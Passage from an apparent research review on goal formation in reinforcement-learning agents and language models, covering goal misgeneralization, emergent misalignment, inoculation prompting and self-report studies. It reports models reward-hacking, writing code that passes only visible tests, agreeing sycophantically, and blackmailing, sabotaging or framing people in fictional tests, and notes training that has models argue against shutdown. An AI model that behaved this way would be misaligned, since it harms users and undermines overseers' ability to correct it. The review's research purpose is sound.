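where σ(v) is the probability that the agent reaches the goal object when it is the only one in the maze. The first factor falls to zero when v reaches 1/τ, and learning then stops. It stops there whichever features the value comes from, so a feature that the agent already values can leave little for a new one to add.

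The fitted strengths of the features are about 8.9 for cross, 4.5 for red and 3.5 for diamond. To illustrate the effect with a simplified example, suppose that features don't affect one another, that the agent starts without preferences and that learning stops when the goal object is worth 1. Each stage of training then divides the difference between the goal object's current value and 1 among its features, in proportion to their strengths.

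| Training | Value of red | Value of diamond | Value of cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.34 | 0 | 0.66 |
| Red diamond | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.71 | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.66 |

After training on the red diamond, the agent already values the red cross at 0.56 because it is red. That leaves 0.44 to learn, and the cross shape gets about two-thirds of it. The diamond shape keeps its value because no diamond appears in the second stage. Offered a blue diamond and a blue cross, this agent would tend to go to the diamond, even though its latest training rewarded only crosses. Reversing the two stages gives the cross more than twice the value. Psychologists have long used a similar model, published by Rescorla in 1972, to explain why an animal that has learned that a light predicts food may learn little about a sound later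 paired with the light.

Brown and Young measured how far the model's predicted choices were from the agents' real ones. The table compares their model with simpler ones and with scores fitted directly to each agent's choices. Lower numbers mean closer predictions.

| What the prediction used | Error |
|---|---|
| Nothing (all outcomes equally likely) | 0.368 |
| Only the last stage of training | 0.204 |
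| All stages, ignoring their order | 0.153 |
| All stages in order (the proposed model) | 0.151 |
| The agent's own choices, with a value for each feature | 0.125 |
| The agent's own choices, with a value for each object | 0.092 |

The proposed model closes about nine-tenths of the gap between blind guessing and the best possible result for a model that adds up feature values. It uses the same 57 fitted numbers for all 298 agents. When Brown and Young fitted it only to one-stage agents, it still predicted the choices of two-stage agents fairly well, with an error of 0.185. Ignoring the first stage makes the predictions much worse, but ignoring the order of the stages makes hardly any difference overall, so order matters mainly when the two goals share a feature.

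All these results come from one kind of network and one learning algorithm in one kind of maze, and each agent had a single random starting point. Brown and Young also doubt that adding up features will work where goals have a more complicated structure. Even in their mazes, a separate value for each object fits noticeably better than a sum of features.

### What consistent choices show about a goal

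An agent can rank objects consistently without representing a goal. If a moth always flew to the brighter of two lamps, an observer could predict its choices perfectly by giving every lamp a score, but the moth would only need to respond to light. A maze agent could similarly step towards whatever most strongly triggers its detectors for red and for crosses, without any representation of reaching an object. The ten latent variables summarise the agent's behaviour and need not correspond to anything in the network's 4.8 million parameters.

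The agents' consistency rules out some explanations. They can't have memorised a route, because every attempt used a new maze, and they can't have learned only a direction, as the CoinRun agents did, because the objects appeared in random places. Whatever they learned guides them through new mazes to objects they have never seen. For predicting the agents' behaviour, knowing this is almost as useful as knowing their goals.

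*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* offers a more formal test of whether behaviour is goal-directed. The test compares how probable an observed path would be if the agent were trying to reach some square with how probable it would be if the agent were a *device* that follows a fixed program. In a small grid, the probability of being goal-directed was 0.9999 for an agent that competently went to the wrong square, and 0.07 for one that had memorised a path and got stuck when it started elsewhere. But a reflex that reliably led to the same square would produce the same path, so the test can't show whether the agent represents where it is going.

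Ruthenis and his critics can both explain why early preferences persist. The critics expect them to persist because training has nothing to correct in an agent that already earns its reward. Ruthenis argues that training weakens a second goal if pursuing it uses resources the agent needs. A preference for blue diamonds uses no resources in a maze that contains only a red cross, so his argument doesn't apply to the agents that trained without distractors. A fairer test would put blue diamonds in the second-stage mazes, where a detour to reach them would lower the agent's score, and measure how quickly the preference faded.

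The agents' preferences resemble a bundle of influences more than a single goal. Colour and shape each contribute a fairly stable amount, and an agent trained on more features pursues more kinds of object. An agent trained in two stages was still interested in diamonds after the second, which suggests it had not inferred from that stage that only red crosses mattered. But it met no diamonds in the second stage, so it had no evidence that they had become worthless.

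### Looking for a goal inside the network

Researchers can also look for the goal directly. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examined a network that seeks cheese in mazes and identified 11 channels, or groups of internal signals, that track where the cheese is. Editing these signals could send the agent towards squares without cheese. In 13 by 13 mazes, editing one channel scored 0.647 on average and editing all 11 scored 0.695, where a higher score means the agent more readily takes the path to the chosen square. Moving the cheese itself worked better, which suggests that the network also tracks the cheese in other ways.

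This changes only the place the agent heads for. One researcher tried to change the kind of thing an agent pursues, using an agent that plays Craftax, a two-dimensional game like Minecraft in which players fight monsters, gather materials and make tools. The agent was a network of about 5 million weights, trained for a billion steps. If it kept track of its current goal internally, a simple classifier should have identified that goal more accurately from the network's signals than from the state of the game. It did not, and attempts to steer the agent using what the classifiers had learned also failed.

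The researcher had more success changing the agent's weights. After training copies of the agent on narrower rewards, such as one for killing cows, they transplanted small sets of weights from the copies into the original. Transplanting between 500 and 50,000 weights, at most 1 per cent of the total, made the original do as well at the new task as the retrained copy. Different tasks seemed to use different weights, and the researcher found no sign of a shared location that could hold any goal. They concluded that the agent had goal-specific reflexes that could be partly redirected, but no long-range reasoning that could serve an arbitrary goal.

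This fits the critics' view that there are separate influences, which training can strengthen one at a time. But the findings are preliminary, and a simple classifier can miss a goal that the network stores in a complicated form. The retraining may also have created some of the new behaviour. If so, the transplanted weights don't show that the original agent already had those goals.

Other networks do learn to plan. In Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares, a careless push can make the level unsolvable. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that had learned the game without a built-in world model or planning procedure. They could tell from its internal signals which way it would later push a box from each square. The agent appeared to build these plans forwards from the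 boxes and backwards from the targets, and to replace routes that turned out to be blocked. The plans improved when the researchers gave it extra time to compute before moving.

Bush and colleagues tested whether the plans controlled the agent's behaviour by editing the signals to try to make it take a longer route than it normally chose. They used 200 levels to test the agent's route and 200 to test the route of a box. The agent took the longer route in 90 to 99 per cent of attempts and pushed the box the longer way in 56 to 81 per cent, depending on which layer of the network they edited. Edits based on untrained classifiers succeeded much less often.

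Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out part of the mechanism in a similar agent. Certain channels in its network each represent a direction, and a strong signal at a square means a box or the agent will leave that square in that direction. The network's weights extend these paths one square at a time, and negative signals at walls and other obstacles stop the paths or erase their last few steps. When the researchers removed the information these channels had carried over from earlier steps, the agent's solve rate fell by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent when they did the same to the remaining channels. By strengthening the weights that extend paths, they also got the agent to solve a 40 by 40 level, although it had trained only on 10 by 10 boards.

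These results support one of Ruthenis's assumptions, that ordinary training can build a search into a network without anyone designing it. They give less support to his account of how the search gets its goal. In Sokoban, the search starts from the boxes and target squares, which the network recognises, and there is no sign that it derived its goal from older heuristics. Training seems to have connected the search directly to the rewarded outcome, which Ruthenis thinks is unlikely in a complicated environment. But Sokoban's targets are always visible and look the same in every level, so his reasons for expecting difficulty hardly apply. The edits changed the agent's route to a solution, so they don't show whether the same search could serve a different goal.

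Planning and heuristics can also compete within one network. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the network of the chess program Leela Chess Zero can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers several lines of play, though the extent of this look-ahead varies greatly with the position. According to *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), the network's learned preferences about moves can override its look-ahead. Ruthenis expects that heuristics can similarly overrule search early in an agent's development. But the chess network had finished training, which suggests that this stage can last, as his critics maintain.

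Finding a representation of a plan or goal is not enough to show that it controls behaviour. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) studied the language model GPT-OSS-20B as it navigated grid worlds. The model's internal states were consistent with pursuing a goal, but replacing some of them did not reliably change what it did. Objects that looked like goals but were irrelevant to the task also influenced its behaviour.

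### Keeping two goals in mind

None of the CoinRun agents so far noticed that two goals fitted its training. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, built one that does. They call this *concept extrapolation*, extending what an agent has learned to situations where its old concepts no longer clearly apply. Their agent works as follows:

1. It trains on levels with the coin at the right-hand end and learns which situations earn reward.
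2. It explores 50 levels with the coin in random places, where it receives no reward, and saves images of what it sees.
3. It compares the new images with its training and produces two candidate reward functions that both fit the training. One turns out to reward reaching the right-hand end, and the other rewards getting the coin.
4. It either pursues the average of the two, which the researchers call being prudent, or shows a person one image that scores highly under each and asks which is right.

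The person's choice provides one bit of information. The agent then trains for another 100,000 steps in the new levels, using the chosen reward function in place of real rewards. The table gives the percentage of levels in which each agent got the coin.

| Agent | Coins collected |
|---|---|
| Moves or jumps right at random | 55.50 |
| Standard training | 59.13 |
| Prudent, with no feedback | 65.42 |
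| With one bit of feedback | 71.70 |

The standard agent did slightly better than random movement to the right, probably only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava. It kept jumping against the end wall, while the agent with feedback sometimes turned back for a coin it had passed. Even the best agent missed more than a quarter of the coins. With 50,000 test levels, the differences between agents are too large to be due to the choice of levels. But the figures come from the developers, and the algorithm is proprietary, so outsiders can't easily check how it arrives at its two candidates.

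An agent can easily be prudent about which goal to pursue in CoinRun, because it can often get the coin and reach the end in the same level. An agent in a corridor with a lamp at one end and an exit at the other could also visit both if it had time. If it had time for only one, averaging the two goals would give it no reason to choose the exit.

The method is close to goal recovery because the agent infers goals that fit its past experience and uses them to learn new behaviour where the old behaviour fails. But it infers them from a record of which situations earned reward rather than from its heuristics, and its designers built in the steps that Ruthenis expects capable agents to develop on their own. The prudent agent's results also support his critics on one point, because it does better in new levels than the standard agent without ever merging its two goals. Settling on one goal improved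 its performance further, but this required a person who knew which goal was right.

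## Whether language models extend trained habits through inferred goals

The maze and CoinRun agents had little to learn from except reward. A language model has trained on an enormous amount of text about why people do things, so after learning a habit it might infer what the habit is for and act on that purpose elsewhere. Researchers can test this by *fine-tuning* a model (training it further on a smaller set of examples). They keep the examples the same, change the apparent reason for them, and see whether the model behaves differently on unrelated tasks.

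### Insecure code with and without an excuse

In the best-known experiment of this kind, *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers a request for code with insecure code. The models then praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. Nadaf's *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that 20 per cent of answers were misaligned on eight questions Betley's team had selected, and 6 per cent on 48 it had preregistered. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) adds that the effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model.

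In two controls, fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, and fine-tuning on the same flawed code mostly did not have it when the user had asked for the code as material for a security course. The models learned to write nearly identical flawed code with or without that request, but the code suggested a careless or malicious author only when the request was absent. The models seem to have responded to the reason for the code as well as to the code itself.

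Nadaf could not reproduce the difference in a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Before fine-tuning, the model gave no misaligned answers to the eight questions. Afterwards, in 400 answers from each fine-tuned version, the rate of misaligned answers was 1.8 to 5.2 per cent for insecure code and 4.5 to 8.0 per cent for the educational version. The educational excuse either made no difference or slightly increased the rate.

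A faint sign of this appeared at the start of training. Nadaf calculated how far the first training step would shift the model from aligned to misaligned answers. The step on insecure code shifted it further than the step on educational code in 69 per cent of 75 groups of prompts, but the difference was only about 7 per cent of the shift the two steps had in common. A first step on harmless chat pointed towards misaligned answers even more directly than one on insecure code, so most of what this measure picks up is unrelated to bad intent.

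### Prompts that account for the behaviour

The educational excuse is an example of *inoculation prompting*, a technique that two teams published under that name in October 2025. Trainers add an instruction that requests or describes the unwanted behaviour to each training example, then leave the instruction out when they use the model.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on school mathematics problems with answers in Spanish and in capital letters. The model carried both habits over to other kinds of question. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered ordinary questions in English, but still often in capitals.

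The team then used three datasets that cause emergent misalignment: the insecure code, examples that taught *reward hacking* (earning a high score without doing the task properly), and unusual tastes in art, music and literature. Adding the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples greatly reduced misaligned answers with all three. The models still showed the narrow habit they had trained on, even when tested without the sentence. The team found similar results with GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen2.5-32B.

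In the insecure-code experiment, a prompt saying that the model's code often has subtle errors also worked. A very similar placebo prompt, which said that the model writes code but didn't mention errors, did not. A difference between the training and test prompts was therefore not enough on its own.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in their own *Inoculation Prompting*, tried the technique on four other unwanted habits:

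- Qwen-2-7B learned to write programs that pass the one visible test and fail the others.
- Llama 3 8B learned to give restaurant reviews a higher score if they mentioned ambiance.
- Gemma 2B learned to agree with users about arithmetic.
- Qwen-2-7B learned to write persuasive but abusive replies to posts on Reddit.

In each case at least some of the prompts reduced the habit, and unrelated instructions such as "Answer in English" did much worse. In the programming task, the model wrote more correct programs after fine-tuning with two of the four inoculation prompts than it had before, although every training example showed cheating. But the technique was sensitive to small changes in wording. In the arithmetic task, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond".

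Models can learn to reward-hack during ordinary training as well as from datasets built to teach it. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) reported that models that had learned to reward-hack also misbehaved in other ways. Brown and Young cite that work among several examples of worrying behaviour in leading models trained on new objectives.

### Three explanations

One explanation is that the model infers from thousands of flawed programs that its goal is to harm users, and then pursues that goal in other ways. Another is that it infers a character. Its earlier training taught it to write in the voices of many kinds of author, and the flawed programs are evidence that this author is reckless or malicious, so it writes that way on every subject. A character may have goals, but it also has attitudes and habits of speech that serve no particular outcome. The third explanation is that the model infers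 nothing, and fine-tuning strengthens whatever internal signals help to produce flawed code, some of which also affect other answers.

All three can account for the effect of an excuse. To see how inference would explain it, suppose that one author in a hundred is malicious, and that malicious authors write flawed code 90 per cent of the time and others 5 per cent of the time. By Bayes' rule, one flawed program raises the probability of malice from 1 to 15 per cent, and a second, independent one raises it to 77 per cent. If the user asked for flawed code, almost any author would supply it, so the probability stays at about 1 per cent. Tan and colleagues suggest something similar when they say that their prompt explains away the apparent malice. The same reasoning works whether the model infers a goal or a character.

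The excuse in the prompt would matter even if the model inferred nothing. At each word, fine-tuning raises the score of the word in the example by an amount proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gave that word. If the prompt raises p from 0.1 to 0.9, then 1 − p falls from 0.9 to 0.1. Training changes the model less, so there is less change to affect its other answers. Tan and colleagues also offer this explanation, in terms of how surprising the data are.

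If surprise is what matters, a prompt should inoculate better the more it brings out the unwanted behaviour before fine-tuning. Wichers and colleagues found correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 between how strongly a prompt did this and how well it inoculated in four of the five cases they tested. In the fifth, with Qwen-2-7B on the programming task, none of the prompts brought out any cheating before fine-tuning, yet they reduced it afterwards. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) likewise reports that prompts meant to inoculate against emergent misalignment often failed to elicit it, perhaps because the original model refused harmful requests. These failures don't refute the explanation, because a prompt can make a response a thousand times more likely and still leave it too rare to appear in a sample.

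A prompt can also account for a habit indirectly. Tan and colleagues first taught a model that "Alice" writes in capitals and "Bob" writes in Spanish, then fine-tuned it on answers written in Spanish and in capitals. Adding "You are Bob" to the fine-tuning examples limited the model's tendency to write in Spanish about as well as an explicit instruction did, but "You are Alice" was less effective at limiting the capitals. This suggests the model could, at least sometimes, use what it had learned about a character to account for a habit.

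Inoculated models can still show the unwanted behaviour. Tan and colleagues found that various system prompts led to misaligned answers, including a prompt about code security that the training had never used. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) reduced such answers by leaving the inoculation prompt off a small set of clean examples, and could make the behaviour depend on a password, but the model still misbehaved when explicitly asked to. This suggests that inoculation partly teaches a conditional rule, such as "write like this when told to". Such a rule is a heuristic in this report's sense, and a model can follow it without working out what the behaviour is for.

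An inferred goal does not easily explain the unusual tastes. One training example names out-of-tune recorder solos as a favourite kind of music, and it is hard to think of an outcome that both this preference and hostility to humans would bring about. They could more easily belong to one character who enjoys offending people. They could also share a feature, since an ordinary assistant would be unlikely to give either answer.

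### What researchers have found inside the models

Nadaf looked for a representation of character before any harmful fine-tuning. The model read the same response twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing them as cautious. Because the response was identical, any difference in the model's internal signals had to come from the description of the speaker. Nadaf summarised these differences as a few directions in the space of signals for each of four subjects, including code and sport. The overlap between the subjects' directions averaged 0.51, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.0008 for random directions.

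Blocking these directions throughout fine-tuning in a model that was learning to give bad advice cut misaligned answers on unrelated questions from 27.7 per cent to zero, while blocking random directions left the rate at 27.5 per cent. Adding the original directions to a model that had never had the harmful fine-tuning produced misaligned answers up to 45.4 per cent of the time. Both results suggest that misalignment spreads to unrelated questions through a representation of the speaker that the model already has, as the character explanation predicts.

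However, the model with blocked directions didn't learn to give bad advice on the training subject either. The intervention may have stopped the habit from forming, leaving nothing to spread. Inoculation is more informative because the narrow habit survives it. Blocking the directions after fine-tuning instead of during it removed about a third of the misaligned answers, so by then the habit seems not to have depended on those directions alone.

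*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) found something similar in four open models. Harmful fine-tuning strengthened a few internal features associated with types of character, and researchers could increase or reduce misalignment by adjusting single features. In a body of text similar to the models' pretraining data, the documents that most activated these features were about villains, domination and harmful agents. Fine-tuning on those documents did not make the models misaligned, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that a language model had written from the same material did.

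This could mean that the models distinguish reading about a villain from answering as one, since only answering as one is evidence about the assistant's own character. The work points instead to the format of the responses or the phrasing typical of language models, either of which could matter without the models inferring anything.

A representation of character is compatible with both remaining explanations, because a model that infers a character must represent it somehow. The explanations differ over whether the representation responds to evidence. Reckless advice about medicine, money and sport is stronger evidence about an author's character than the same amount of reckless advice about medicine alone, so a model that draws inferences should generalise more from the mixture. Nadaf tested this by spreading a fixed amount of bad data over four subjects. The probability of misaligned answers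 rose slightly more than expected from the subjects' separate effects, but this difference changed sign when Nadaf also included the probability of aligned answers. Of the judged answers, 26.9 per cent were misaligned after training on the mixture, compared with an average of 15.4 per cent after training on a single subject, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) considers another possibility, that harmful fine-tuning damages the model's ability to keep different characters apart. The assistant's bad behaviour would then come from this damage rather than from a conclusion about who it is. To separate the two explanations, the paper proposes adding a second training objective that preserves how the original model answers questionnaires in different roles. If the assistant still became harmful, that would suggest the damage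 is not necessary for the bad behaviour.

These studies favour a representation of character over a feature that happens to be shared, though not decisively, and they provide little evidence of an inferred goal. None of them tested whether a model chooses its actions for their outcomes. Researchers could check this with a version of the devaluation test, by fine-tuning a model to write flawed code and then asking it to repair a program in which a flaw would help the user, for example by letting them back into their own locked account. A model with the goal of harming users should write secure code here, while a model with only a habit should still write flawed code.

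### Whether models can say what they have learned

A model that had inferred the purpose of a habit might be able to state it. *Connecting the Dots* (2024), an early study of this kind of ability, concerned facts about the world. It describes fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on 25,225 statements about the distances and directions of known cities from five places identified only by codes. One of these places, City 50337, was Paris, but no training example revealed this. The model could then correctly answer questions about which country the place was in or what people ate there more often than a baseline that allowed for lucky guesses.

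In another task, a model trained on inputs and outputs of unnamed mathematical functions could often write down a function's definition without writing out any reasoning. It did worse when it was instead given up to 200 of the examples in its prompt. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on the four tasks given to both, but the ability was unreliable, and the model failed completely on some functions.

Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) extended this to a model's own behaviour in *Tell me about yourself*. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) groups the two abilities together because in both, the model infers a pattern that isn't stated in any single training example. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) recounts, for instance, that a model fine-tuned on insecure code can output "The code I write is insecure".

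Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated three of the experiments with open models. One model learned to prefer risky gambles and another to write insecure code. Others learned to manoeuvre a person into saying a secret word, "ring" or "spring", without saying it themselves. The researchers then asked the models questions such as "Do you write secure or insecure code?" The table gives the percentage of answers that correctly described the training. For the last column, the researchers left the original model unchanged and added one fixed set of numbers, a *steering vector*, to its internal signals.

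| Trained behaviour | Added weights in every layer | Minimal added weights in one layer | Steering vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking risks | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Insecure code | 82 | 85 | 87 |
| Getting someone to say "ring" | 72 | 66 | 66 |
| Getting someone to say "spring" | 68 | 56 | 61 |

A single vector is enough, which suggests a modest explanation of some of these answers. A push towards risk could make a model choose the risky gamble and also reply "risk" when asked which it prefers, without examining its own behaviour. The vectors for risk and for insecure code were also unrelated. Swapping one for the other produced correct self-descriptions only 10 to 22 per cent of the time, so the models don't seem to have one general way of knowing what they do.

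Most of these answers also describe a heuristic, not a goal. "The code I write is insecure" doesn't explain what the insecure code is for. The word game comes closer, because the model has to name an outcome it was steering towards. But in the tests, the model only had to identify the word or talk about it. To show that the model had a goal it could use, researchers would have to test whether it could find new ways to get the word said when its usual conversational moves were impossible.

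### When a model's account and its behaviour part

A model may describe its policy correctly without being guided by that description. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) tested three sizes of GPT-4.1. They made the models misaligned by training them on 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or 6,000 examples of insecure code, then tried to reverse this by fine-tuning on correct answers or secure code. At each stage they scored how harmful the models' answers were, how often the models said they would choose a harmful option, and how harmful the models rated themselves. The scores run from 0 to 1 and are averaged over the three sizes.

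| Measure | Wrong trivia | After correct trivia | Insecure code | After secure code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness of answers | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Stated harmful intentions | 0.92 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Self-rated harmfulness | 0.62 | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.23 |

Before any fine-tuning, all of these scores were close to zero. Across 15 models the rank correlation between self-rating and behaviour was 0.79, so the self-ratings were informative. But fine-tuning on correct trivia restored the self-ratings much more fully than the behaviour. The gap was largest in the two smaller models, which rated themselves as fairly harmless but still gave harmful answers. The harmfulness score counts only the worst of ten answers to each question, which probably widens the gap, but the same scoring applied at every stage. If the models had chosen their answers by consulting their stated intentions,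 self-ratings and behaviour should have improved together.

Other studies found mixed evidence on how closely models' self-descriptions follow their behaviour. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) trained models to explain their own behaviour while other training data changed that behaviour. The explanations changed to match, although the training data did not include the new explanations. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports that what models say about themselves is largely generic. Training made models better at predicting how readily they would agree with statements, but it also changed how readily they agreed, so researchers have to measure the behaviour again after training to judge the predictions' accuracy.

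*Self-CTRL* (2026) worked in the opposite direction, training a model to follow rules it had stated. The model's behaviour became easier to predict, but it was about as easy to predict without seeing the rules as with them. The original rules were vague, and following them made the model more conventional in general. The work also suggests that the model may have learned to obey its rules only on the training prompts. If so, even training meant to make a model follow its stated rules can leave it with another set of habits that apply only to prompts like those in training.

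### Training on reasons

The experiments so far test whether a model can find the reason for a habit. Developers can also supply the reason and see whether the model then extends the habit further, which skips the first step of goal recovery and tests the later ones.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic tested the company's model Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where an AI system could pursue its assigned goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. It did so 22 per cent of the time. They then fine-tuned it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in similar situations, and the rate fell only to 15 per cent. When the assistant in the examples also discussed its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, and with nearly three times as much of this data it fell to about 1 per cent.

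A much smaller dataset did equally well. In its examples, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice that follows Claude's *constitution*, Anthropic's statement of the values it wants the model to have. None of the examples tempted the AI system itself, so the model had to apply what it learned from giving advice to its own actions. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each response to fit the constitution better. Without that step, the rate was 19 per cent.

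This is good evidence that the content of an explanation matters, but the comparison doesn't isolate this effect, because rewriting improved the advice in other ways besides making the reasons clearer. An inferred character would also explain the results at least as well as an inferred goal. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI system in the story had a name other than Claude, and Kutasov and colleagues found that training on fictional stories about well-behaved AI systems also helped.

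De la Fuente and Conmy (2026) ran a cleaner but much simpler experiment in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*. They trained Qwen3-4B to box its final answers to mathematics problems, then asked it other kinds of questions. The table gives the percentage of its answers to these other questions that contained a box.

| Training examples | Boxed answers outside mathematics |
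|---|---|
| Boxed answers alone | 10.3 |
| With "I always put my final answer in" a box | 94.5 |
| With the same sentence, but no training on the box itself | 97.4 |
| With a neutral sentence about a larger set of problems | 62.5 |

The added sentence states a rule without giving its purpose. The researchers think it works largely because the model learns to write the sentence and then tends to act consistently with what it has written. A purpose that a model writes down might guide its behaviour in the same way. The researchers don't know why the neutral sentence, which doesn't mention boxes, accounts for more than half of the improvement. Other filler sentences had smaller effects, down to 21.5 per cent. Any study that adds reasons to its training data therefore needs a control that adds irrelevant text of the same kind.

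In two further tests, de la Fuente and Conmy trained Qwen3.5-4B to care about animals or to argue against being shut down. Models trained on answers with explicit reasons showed more of the behaviour in new situations than models trained on answers that made the same recommendation on ordinary practical grounds. But the scores depended partly on how much concern or reasoning a model expressed, and a model trained to express concern will express more of it.

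Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) come closest to holding the habit fixed and changing only the purpose. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, they trained models on documents that discussed how the model should behave and why, then fine-tuned them. Two models given the same fine-tuning could end up with different values, depending on which documents they had seen. The behaviour in the fine-tuning examples was consistent with several purposes, and the earlier documents seem to have determined which one the model applied in new situations. The early goals of Brown and Young's maze agents influenced later learning in a similar way.

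How long such effects last is uncertain. Kutasov and colleagues report that the benefits of their documents survived later reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that the effects of training on documents about misaligned AI tended to disappear once the model had learned to reason at length. Those effects also did not extend to more realistic tests, on which documents about aligned and misaligned AI led to about the same scores. The two studies used different models and documents, so their results don't directly contradict each other. De la Fuente and Conmy found that ordinary, harmless fine-tuning could erase a behaviour that a model had learned together with its reasons, though the behaviour held up better in models that had first been trained on the explanatory documents.
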